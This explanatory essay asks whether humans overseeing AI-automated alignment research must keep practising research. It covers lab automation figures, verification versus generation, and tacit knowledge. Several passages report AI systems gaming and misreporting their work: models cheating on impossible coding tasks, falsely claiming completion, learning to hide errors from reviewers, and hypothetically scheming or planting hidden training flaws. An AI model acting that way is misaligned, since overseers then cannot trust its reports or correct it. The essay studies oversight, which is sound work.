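# Do the humans who oversee AI alignment research need to stay able to do it themselves?

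## What do humans still do when AI carries out alignment research, and which skills are in question?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. Researchers at AI companies, universities, government institutes and non-profits frame a question, design and run an experiment (usually by training or testing a model) and interpret the result. AI agents, which are language models that write code, run programs and pursue a task for hours at a time, now do a growing part of this work. When agents do much or most of it, it is called automated alignment research. People then spend less time producing research and more time setting tasks and judging the results. Researchers disagree about whether people need regular hands-on practice to keep judging this work reliably.

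### An example: training a model not to deceive

Deception is one of the faults that alignment researchers try to remove from models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner say a model is deceptive when, under pressure, it states something it "privately knows to be false". There are public benchmarks for measuring deception, each a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. Working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the three researchers had five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to train deception out of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model.

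Each agent read a survey of earlier methods, picked a candidate and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Monitoring models then checked the agent's code against the paper and a list of forbidden shortcuts. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agent repeated this cycle with new ideas for up to 48 hours. Each benchmark score was converted to the share of the possible improvement that training achieved, (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline), where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect score. A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has achieved half the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

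Chen and colleagues ran the same procedure on ten faults, including flattering the user's opinions and complying with disguised harmful requests. For all ten, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety wrote down 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues concede, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

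In this study, people still chose the ten faults, selected and validated the benchmarks, decided what would count as cheating, and drew the conclusions. Chen and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour, in which a person chooses or builds the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

They also picked these faults because they could use a benchmark to test whether a fix worked, instead of relying on fallible human judgement. Much alignment research has no such benchmark, including work on scalable oversight, which uses AI assistance to let people supervise work they could not judge alone. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute call a task a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" if it lacks clear evaluation criteria and human judgement on it is systematically flawed. An agent's errors on such a task can go unnoticed, so the skill of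 whoever checks the work matters more.

### How far automation has gone

Anthropic published a measure of its own automation in September 2026. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 the AI "leads", which means "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a human supervises, corrects the course and approves the output (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). By this measure Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the human can do everything the AL4 definition requires without understanding the work.

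The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), described how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated Claude's level of involvement, so Anthropic's models were rating their own contribution. Claude had led less than 1% of the work in February. By August it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, though it ran none of the measured work with full autonomy. The 26% figure covers all of the company's AI research and development, so the share for alignment research alone may be higher or lower.

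OpenAI made a comparable claim in the same month. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by the company's own measurements, it now had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. According to OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

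METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), dated 5 November, gives a newer estimate from outside the companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's researchers nonetheless use AI mainly as an assistant. METR's understanding, which ETV Bharat quoted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), is that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training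 a model.

The direction of change is clear enough, but its size in alignment research is unclear. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures are self-reported. METR worked from data that Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also measured how fast models improve on well-specified tasks, not the share of alignment research that agents perform. Staff impressions are weaker evidence still. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers little weight, because employees had put little effort into them and because one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on the subject as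 almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

### The work left to people

Even where agents do nearly all the experiments, humans still choose the questions, check individual results, and combine results into an overall safety assessment.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how responsibility usually grows with experience at companies: new employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, more experienced ones receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. In alignment research, the most senior might decide whether to spend a month reducing deception on existing benchmarks or to ask whether those benchmarks would catch deception by a more capable model. Agents have made some headway in choosing what to work on. When Chen and colleagues gave agents a human researcher's idea, the agents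 did no better than when they chose their own direction. But the agents were choosing only among methods for a goal that people had already set, and nobody asked them to judge the goal.

Checking means judging whether a finished piece of research is correct and what it shows. Suppose an agent reports that its method has halved how often a model deceives. A checker would want to know whether test questions had leaked into the training data, whether the model had become more honest or had only learnt to avoid committing itself, and whether the result would hold for a larger model. Chen and colleagues handed several such checks to software, including the search for leaked data. The volume of research makes it hard for people to check more than a sample. The technology outlet The Decoder reported that human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company also monitors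 what its agents do, which is a separate task from checking their research. Automated systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and pass the 50 or so most urgent to a person, according to IT之家.

An overall safety assessment is a judgement, based on all the evidence, of how likely the next AI system is to be safe. No single experiment settles it, and competent people can interpret the same evidence differently. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives an outside opinion on one part of it. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A similar disagreement followed in November, when Anthropic stated in the filing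 for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. That threshold is roughly twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that the company had probably crossed it already.

Oversight includes all three jobs: checking the research, choosing its directions, and deciding what to rely on. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says that people have oversight of AI research only to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it. By this definition, a manager who approves every result without understanding any of them has some control but no oversight.

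### Which skill, and who must have it

Production skill is the ability to do research oneself, from framing the question to designing and running the experiment and interpreting the result. It overlaps only partly with the ability to check research. A researcher producing the deception result has to think of a method, build the training data, notice when a run has gone wrong and decide what to try next. Someone checking it can start with a finished paper, the code and a table of scores, and look for where the argument fails. The dispute is over how far the ability to check depends on the ability to produce.

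"Do overseers need production skill?" can mean several things, and an answer to one version does not settle the others.

The question may be whether an overseer must once have been able to do the research themselves. If past ability is enough, researchers who trained before agents took over the experiments remain qualified, and the problem is with newcomers who have never completed a project by hand.

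The question may be whether overseers must keep their research skills current. If they must, experienced researchers also become less qualified to judge the work as their skills fade and the field's methods change.

The question may instead be whether every overseer must have the skill or only some of them. Bodkin and colleagues propose a group standard for a related matter, understanding. In their comprehension audits, independent auditors examine the people responsible for a piece of AI research orally and without AI assistance. The group passes if, for each key aspect of the work, at least one member understands it. A laboratory could apply the same standard to production skill by keeping a small practised group among a larger number of reviewers.

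A practice regime is a rule that researchers regularly do research themselves so that they keep their production skill. One form sets aside periods when researchers work without AI assistance. Another reserves certain problems entirely for humans. A third has overseers take turns running experiments themselves, so that each does so every few months. A comprehension audit is not a practice regime, since a researcher could pass one by studying an agent's work closely without ever having produced anything similar.

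### The two positions

On one view, overseers don't need to keep practicing research themselves, because checking a result is easier than producing it and a person can judge good work without being able to do it. Similarly, few programmers now write assembly language, the low-level code that corresponds closely to a processor's own instructions, and Chan and colleagues observe that higher-level languages let developers build more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. They add that automation might help overseers by freeing researchers' time for review, leaving far more extensive records than people do, and letting AI tools do part of the checking, though they don't claim that these benefits will prevail. Practice also takes time from the few people qualified to review the work. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour and paid their human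 researchers $150 an hour. If AI capabilities keep advancing while safety researchers repeat by hand what agents do faster, the delay is itself dangerous.

Supporters of practice reply that judging new research draws on tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. They usually gain it by doing the work or by working beside others who do. Someone who has spent months on failed training runs may distrust a clean result for reasons that no checklist covers. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers with less hands-on involvement could lose the "detailed, ground-level understanding" they need to find errors. Some researchers report that this is already happening. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work that models drive. An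 Anthropic employee described days on which everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Supporters argue that reviewers will also find it hard to notice their own loss of skill, because a reviewer who can no longer recognise a certain kind of error will approve work that contains it. They therefore think it is worth accepting slower research to keep reviewers whose approval is reliable.

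## Is checking alignment research easier than producing it?

The main argument against having overseers regularly practice alignment research is that checking research is easier than producing it. This argument draws on computer science, where finding an answer can be far harder than checking one.

### Problems whose answers are quick to check

Lecture slides from Stanford use Sudoku to distinguish a program that solves a puzzle from a verifier, which only checks a proposed answer. Checking a completed 9×9 grid takes 27 steps, one for each row, column and box, which must contain the digits 1 to 9 once. Finding the answer can take far longer, because a grid with 50 empty cells has 9⁵⁰ possible fillings and a solver may have to try many of them.

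Computer scientists call the class of such problems NP. A yes-or-no question, such as "does this Sudoku have a solution?", belongs to NP if every "yes" has a supporting answer that a verifier can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of questions that a program can answer from scratch in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but not to solve.

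The definition doesn't require a "no" answer to be easy to check. If the verifier rejects a completed grid, the puzzle may have a different solution or none at all. Reviewing research has a similar asymmetry. When someone points out a bug in a study, others can quickly check it, but there is rarely an equally short way to show that a study has no bugs.

### Applying the idea to alignment research

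Paul Christiano, who co-wrote one of the first proposals for scalable oversight, has summed up the idea as "verification is easier than generation". John Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, rejects this claim but describes a model of delegation that Christiano built on it. A person does a little work on a question and passes parts of it to several AI systems. Each system does a little work and passes on smaller parts, until the parts are small enough to answer immediately. The person relies on being able to judge the work that comes back.

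In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system that does alignment research and having people evaluate its output "instead of doing this work ourselves". He argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields. For example, sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play at that level, and buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. Companies assess employees in far less time than the employees spend working.

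Leike's closest comparison is with academic peer review. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while its four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they agreed on acceptance 77% of the time, and they agreed on accepting the most highly rated papers 94% of the time. The 77% is less impressive given that NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, because two committees each accepting a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Two committees can also agree because both missed the same error.

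Leike adds that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would have a serious problem even without AI, because someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anybody else, and every developer would have to find its own solution. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people who judge a colleague's research often have good evidence that the colleague is trying to do it well, and not merely to win approval. They may lack that evidence about an AI system, and would then depend more on examining the research itself.

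Leike names some exceptions to the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. Telling a genuine signature from a forgery is harder than signing your own name. Work designed to mislead may also be much harder to evaluate. An AI system could plant a hidden flaw in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know about this trick would miss it. If a piece of code might be too dangerous to run, rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it, and a reviewer in that position needs to be able to write the code themselves. In a recorded talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives similar exceptions but still claims that evaluation is easier than production for academic research, including alignment research.

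### The program that halts

Wentworth objects that NP contains only problems whose answers are quick to check, so the analogy with NP cannot show that answers in general are quick to check. His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. Such a program is easy to write, for example one that prints a word and ends, but no method can check for every possible program whether it halts.

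Defenders of the argument replied that a reviewer doesn't have to accept every program an agent delivers. If one is too complicated to follow, the reviewer can ask for a simpler one, or for a proof that it halts. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, supports this reply mathematically by showing that finding true statements about what a program does is harder than checking statements that someone has already supplied.

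The reply depends on reviewers noticing when they don't understand something. A commenter on Wentworth's essay distinguishes work a reviewer is unsure about from work the reviewer has misread but feels sure about. The second is more dangerous, because a reviewer who is unsure can ask for an explanation. The commenter thinks confident misreadings are rare "with a good reviewer", but that doesn't settle what makes a reviewer good.

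The two sides also argued about software security. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, because an attacker can hide it in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. But once someone points out the hole, others can usually confirm it quickly. One AI system could therefore search another's work for flaws, and people would only have to judge the flaws it reported. A sceptic answered that this process can only confirm flaws, so when the reports stop, the reviewer still doesn't know whether the program is safe or the search missed something.

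### Easier than producing, or easy?

Wentworth thinks Christiano is really making a stronger assumption, that checking is generally easy, and he disputes it. He says that if he picked a random item in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find that it was worse than it needed to be, in ways he hadn't noticed when he bought it. For example, his neck has often gotten sore at a desk, and it took him some examination to find that the position of the chair and screen was the cause. Since buyers don't know what to look for, companies have little reason to fix such faults. He expects people who delegate alignment research to have the same trouble spotting flaws.

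Several commenters replied that he was attacking the wrong claim. One commenter said they don't much care whether a refrigerator has hidden faults unless building a better one would be easier than finding them. Another said they can tell that a chair is comfortable or that a bottle holds water without being able to make either. People gain a great deal from goods they couldn't have produced, even imperfect ones.

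Knowing that checking research is easier than producing it is enough to decide how people should divide a fixed number of hours, but not to estimate how many errors will get through. Suppose a study takes 1,000 hours to produce and only 50 to review, and the review catches nine in ten serious errors. If agents deliver 200 studies a year and a fifth of them contain a serious error, four flawed studies will still pass review each year.

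Wentworth argues that delegating alignment fails if even one property is both necessary for safety and hard to check, such as whether a system deceives people strategically. In a refrigerator, by contrast, a few missed faults are tolerable. A commenter who thinks checking is usually easier than producing answered that partial checks still help, because developers who catch simple forms of deception learn how readily their training produces it and can stop until they understand it better. But the commenter gave developers a "pretty low" chance of succeeding just by filtering out the deception they can detect. So even if checking alignment research is much easier than producing it, checking may not be reliable enough for the decisions that matter most.

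### Less effort does not mean less skill

The argument that overseers don't need to practice research depends on who is able to check it, and the time checking takes doesn't show that. In some of Leike's examples, the checker has no production skill. Sports fans can rely on the rules and the scoreboard, and a buyer can try out a phone. But Leike also describes products that buyers can't check so easily, such as food supplements. Supplements often lack the ingredients or benefits on the label, buyers can't tell without laboratory equipment, and poor products flood the market.

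Unlike sports fans, most NeurIPS reviewers produce the kind of work they judge, so the 12-hour figure is for trained researchers. It doesn't show how long someone who had never run an experiment would need, or whether extra time would help that person at all. Carlsmith doubts that it would in a comparable case, where a huge team of ordinary online workers evaluates new research in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics. Even if someone split the job into small pieces and AI systems debated the relevant points for them, the team would seem poorly placed to judge the result. But his example concerns people who never learnt the field, and experienced researchers who have stopped running experiments are in a much better position.

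In the discussion of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth says that outsourcing intellectual work usually succeeds under one of three conditions: the buyer could have done the work personally, as when a software manager assigns a task to a programmer; the buyer wants a standard product, such as a simple will; or the real aim is only to keep up appearances. He thinks clients in other cases rely mainly on experts who can tell when other experts are getting it wrong, as doctors can with doctors. His uncle, who runs a septic business, hired someone to write an app to track customers and got what Wentworth calls a mess. The uncle could see that the app was slow and full of bugs, but he could not tell beforehand which developers were competent.

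Jonathan Paulson objected that Apple produces iPhones even though neither Tim Cook nor any other single person could design one. Wentworth replied that a leader doesn't need to be able to do all the work, only any individual part of it that isn't a standard product. He guessed that Steve Jobs basically could do this and Cook could not, and he blamed Cook's inability for Apple's lack of another product as important as the iPhone. Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, offered cases where engineering was hard but judging success was easy. Anyone could see that the Apollo 11 astronauts had walked on the moon and come home, so John F. Kennedy could have offered a large prize for the achievement without knowing how to build a rocket. But Louis XV couldn't have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because his century had no standard method of testing whether a medicine worked.

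The moon landing is the better argument, since Wentworth's judgements of Jobs and Cook are guesses that nobody can easily test. But it applies only to projects whose success an outsider can see. DirectedEvolution agreed with Wentworth that nobody has a test that would show an outsider whether alignment as a whole has succeeded, although parts of the work may have one. If Wentworth is right about the parts without a test, overseers need to be able to do them. He requires that the buyer *could* do the work, and a researcher who has stopped running experiments may still be able to. His argument therefore supports training overseers as researchers, but it doesn't by itself show that they need regular practice afterwards.

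### Which alignment research is easy to check?

Carlsmith sorts research by how it can be evaluated. What he calls number-go-up research can be judged by whether a clear measurement improves. Some alignment research works this way, including efforts to reduce how often a model flatters users or cheats on tasks.

Much alignment research, such as interpretability (the study of how a model works internally), is closer to biology or physics. Carlsmith calls this kind of work normal science. People evaluating it ask whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret it and what the interpretation predicts. They can't answer these questions with a single score, but they can with further experiments. Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly strong record of evaluating such work, so he is reasonably optimistic about automating it.

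Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual research, where experiments and mathematical proof don't help much and people have to rely on thinking and arguing. In alignment, this includes working out how an advanced system might become dangerous, criticising methods that nobody can test yet, and combining evidence into a case that a system is safe. He compares this research to philosophy, where disagreements often persist. He hopes that experiments alone can produce an AI researcher as good as the best humans, which could then help with the conceptual work. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* also argues that safety research resembles research in other fields more than people assume, but grants that nobody can safely test a method on a superintelligent system.

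Conceptual thinking can matter in ordinary experiments too. A reader of Carlsmith's essay found two figures for how long cells take to reabsorb a neurotransmitter (a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells), about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. The reader concluded that one experiment rested on a false assumption and had measured something else, apparently the time the chemical takes to clear the gap between cells. Experiments can test this explanation, as Carlsmith answered, but only once someone has thought of it. The reader added that people can usually confirm an AI system's claim that a paper is missing something specific, but not its claim that nothing is missing.

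*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, classifies the tasks within a project as crisp or fuzzy. A crisp task, such as writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has done it correctly. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but their judgement is systematically flawed on others, which the paper calls hard to supervise. Its historical example is the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. They accepted it for decades without good evidence, until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 forced them to give it up. Their mistake did no serious harm, but alignment researchers who wrongly conclude that a system is safe may find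 out only after its deployment has done serious harm.

This classification shows why a measurable result can still be hard to check. An agent searching for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the tests and how to interpret what the model does, even though its task looks crisp. Each decision affects whether the final number is meaningful.

In proposing future experiments, Bowkis and colleagues describe tasks that a domain expert can supervise easily but a non-expert cannot. An overseer's ability to do the work themselves is most likely to matter on these tasks. It matters less on clearly defined tasks that software can check, and it isn't enough on tasks where experts' judgement is also flawed. Nobody has measured how much alignment research is of the first kind.

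### Why agents' errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents' research could contain more undetected errors than human research even if no agent intends to deceive anyone. This is partly because developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so agents learn to avoid the errors that reviewers catch. The errors that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

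In 2022, commenters on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a post linking to Leike's plan, raised the same problem. One illustrated it with made-up numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible research proposals would look promising to a reviewer and only 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct, a system that searches only for promising-looking proposals would almost never find a correct one. Another commenter replied that the same calculation would imply that human researchers almost never produce correct proposals, though they sometimes do. They also argued that fooling people is easier than doing good work only when the review is short, and that good work soon becomes the easier way to pass a long review by informed critics.

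Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. Reviewers may not think to look for this error, though it is easy to fix. Future agents might rely on arguments that no human can follow. And because agents produce research quickly, reviewers may feel pressure to hurry.

Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. They say many such errors are still relatively easy to catch, but they worry about later agents working on tasks that are harder to verify.

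These reasons only partly justify regular practice. A reviewer who has made and found many mistakes in experiments may recognise similar ones in an agent's work, but that experience may help little with mistakes that people rarely make. Practice won't help with an argument that no human can follow. When there is too much research to review, practice takes up hours that reviewers could have spent checking it.

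### When ten good studies mislead

Reviewers could check every study correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about a system. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes ten papers, each providing evidence that the next system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the papers all depend on the same questionable theory of how AI systems behave, they may all be wrong.

Suppose that scheming and not scheming seem equally likely at first, and that each of ten papers reports a result that is three times as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory they all rely on is false, and that if it is false, a scheming system would have produced the same results as a safe one. Then the odds against scheming can't rise above 10 to 1, however many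 more papers rely on that theory, and the probability that the system is scheming remains at least about 9%.

Human researchers also share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' work to be more correlated, because agents may share training data and even be copies of the same model. Someone who reads one paper at a time won't find a false assumption that all the papers share. The reader has to ask what the papers have in common and what would follow if it were false. Picking out only the most important papers makes the evidence easier to combine, but if an agent picks them, people have to trust its judgement.

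### Checking a claim that deception has fallen

Suppose an agent reports that its new training method halves deception. The model gave deceptive answers to 400 of 1,000 test questions before training and to 200 afterwards. The result looks simple to check because it is just two numbers.

The checker has to know that the code does what the report describes. Software can do much of this checking by rerunning the training, confirming the scores and comparing the code with the written method. It can also calculate the statistical uncertainty, which for 1,000 independent questions is about 4 percentage points either side of the 20-point fall. But if the questions are variations on only 20 scenarios, the evidence is closer to 20 observations than to 1,000. The checker has to notice that the questions resemble one another to choose the right calculation.

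The checker also needs to compare the fall in deception with a fair baseline. If ordinary training on honest answers would have reduced the rate to 25%, the new method accounts for only five points of the fall. Running this comparison is mechanical, but choosing the baseline requires knowing which rival methods are strong and how much tuning they need. The checker should also ask how many methods the agent tried. If it tried 150 methods that had no effect and scored each on a fresh sample of 1,000 questions, the luckiest would still appear to reduce deception by around four points. Software can correct for this luck by retesting the best-scoring method on new questions.

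Another possibility is leakage, in which information about the test reaches the model and raises its score. Software can easily find test questions copied word for word into the training data. Paraphrased questions are harder to find, and some leaks don't involve the questions at all. For example, a model might recognise a test from a file name or from the way an agent writes its prompts. Suspecting such a leak takes judgement, but testing for it may then be simple. The checker can rename the files or have someone else rewrite the prompts, and see whether the score changes.

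The checker must then decide whether the benchmark measures deception. Counting a false answer as a lie requires some evidence of what the model believes. A benchmark might ask a question in a neutral setting, treat the answer as the model's belief, and ask again when the model has a reason to lie. The method could lower the score by making the model honest, but it could also do so by making the model vaguer, or by changing its answers in the neutral setting so that its later falsehoods no longer count as lies. Extra measurements can separate these explanations, but only if the checker thinks of them. The checker can't tell from the score alone that it measures the wrong thing, just as repeating the neurotransmitter experiments couldn't reveal the false assumption behind one of them.

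Finally, the checker has to judge how far the result generalises. Software can repeat the experiment on other models and on benchmarks the agent never saw, but nobody can run it on a system that doesn't exist yet, or safely deploy a powerful system to find out whether it deceives people when the stakes are high. So the checker has to estimate how far a result from a small model applies to a much more capable one, which may be better at recognising tests. Bowkis and colleagues use a judgement of this kind as their example of what remains fuzzy even after someone divides a safety assessment into smaller questions.

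Software can therefore do most of the work of checking code, rerunning comparisons and searching for copied questions. People still have to choose the comparisons, think of unusual leaks, decide what the benchmark measures and estimate how far the result generalizes. These judgements may take a few hours, while the study would have taken a human team months. Whether people can make them well without having run such experiments depends on how much of the skill is tacit.

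## Does judging new research need knowledge that only doing it gives?

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but can't explain how they do it. Polanyi thought that scientists depend on this kind of tacit knowledge too. Supporters of regular practice apply his idea to overseers, and their argument makes four claims:

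1. People need tacit knowledge to do research well.
2. They gain it only by doing research, or by working closely with people who do.
3. They need the same knowledge to judge other people's research, at least when that research is new.
4. The knowledge fades or goes out of date when they stop.

If all of this is true, overseers who stop doing alignment research will gradually get worse at judging it. But the argument fails if judging research doesn't take the same knowledge as doing it, even if doing it takes a lot of tacit skill.

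### What the laser papers left out

The best-known evidence that research depends on tacit knowledge comes from physicists who tried to copy a laser. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had reached. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how the design spread. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed members of each.

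Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several groups had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Even a close look at a working model often wasn't enough, and groups whose first attempt failed went back with more questions. But anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

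In an interview with Physics Today, Collins gave an example of what the laser's circuit diagram left out. Someone working only from the diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode would be too long, and its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) would stop the laser from working. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

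Written information could also mislead. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that followed this advice couldn't make them. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that sharing this information would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

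Every laboratory that taught another had a working laser of its own. Twice, people tried to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both attempts failed. This finding is the most relevant to overseers, because a manager who has read every report on a project without running any of its experiments is in a similar position to those go-betweens.

Some of the missing knowledge was secret rather than tacit in Polanyi's sense. A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that its articles proved the work had succeeded without showing rivals how to repeat it. Some was unknown to everyone, since one builder held four mutually contradictory theories of how the laser worked.

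A bigger problem for the argument is that Collins studied people learning to build a laser, and anyone could see whether a laser worked. He chose the case partly for this reason. His study therefore supports the claims about doing research and passing on the skill, but offers little evidence about judging research.

Experts who had to judge the laser without seeing it run got it wrong. The inventors went ahead despite being told, both verbally and in writing, that the principle could not possibly work. The first journal they sent their article to rejected it because the referee found the work not particularly interesting. Tacit knowledge can include a field's shared prejudices, which may feel just like insight to the people who hold them.

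*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a later case that comes closer to judging research. Russian scientists had measured the quality factor of sapphire, which expresses how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. Western scientists didn't repeat the measurements until the summer of 1999, about 20 years later, and Collins blames at least part of the delay on tacit knowledge that the Russians hadn't passed on. The obvious way to check the result was to repeat it, so the checkers needed much the same skill as the original experimenters. Alignment researchers have an advantage, because they can usually rerun an agent's code without knowing how to write it, but they can't learn from rerunning it whether the agent chose the right experiment.

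### What might be tacit in alignment research

Suppose an agent reports that its training method cut deception from 40% to zero in every run without weakening the model's other abilities. A researcher who has trained many models may distrust this before finding anything wrong, because in their experience results vary between runs and improvements usually make something else worse. Someone new to the field would just see an excellent result. The experienced researcher would check the scoring program first. Their suspicion doesn't prove anything, but it helps them decide what to check when time is limited.

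Similar experience may help with choosing a baseline, since someone who has tuned the rival method before may know that another week of work would have made it perform as well as the new one. Experience could also help in deciding whether to continue a line of research that keeps failing for another month or stop it.

People can put some of this knowledge into words. Once a researcher has noticed a leak, such as a revealing file name, they can add it to a checklist. Similarly, a later article on the laser included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, far more detail than the early papers gave. Even so, a university laboratory that set out to follow it first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct.

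Collins thought the TEA laser was an unusually good case for his study because the field was new, so scientists hadn't picked up its tacit knowledge during their training. Alignment research is also new and its methods change quickly, so much of what its researchers know is probably still unwritten, though nobody has measured how much. A reviewer who can't explain a suspicion also can't easily show that it is more than a habit. A better test is whether people who can do a task judge it more accurately than people who can't.

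### Do weak performers make weak judges?

Kruger and Dunning argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) that doing something well often takes the same skills as recognising whether anyone has done it well. They are best known for the claim that unskilled people overrate themselves, but one of their experiments tested how well people judge others.

In that experiment, 84 students at Cornell University took a 20-question grammar test. For each question, they decided whether the underlined part of a sentence was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it. Four to six weeks later, 17 students who had scored in the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter came back. Each received five other students' completed tests and estimated how many answers were right on each one.

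The weaker students were worse at marking. Their marks correlated with the true scores at 0.37 on average, compared with 0.66 for the stronger students. Their marks were wrong by about 3.5 questions per test, and the stronger students' by about 1.8. After seeing other people's answers, the weaker students still believed that they had done better than most, while the stronger students correctly raised their estimates of their own results.

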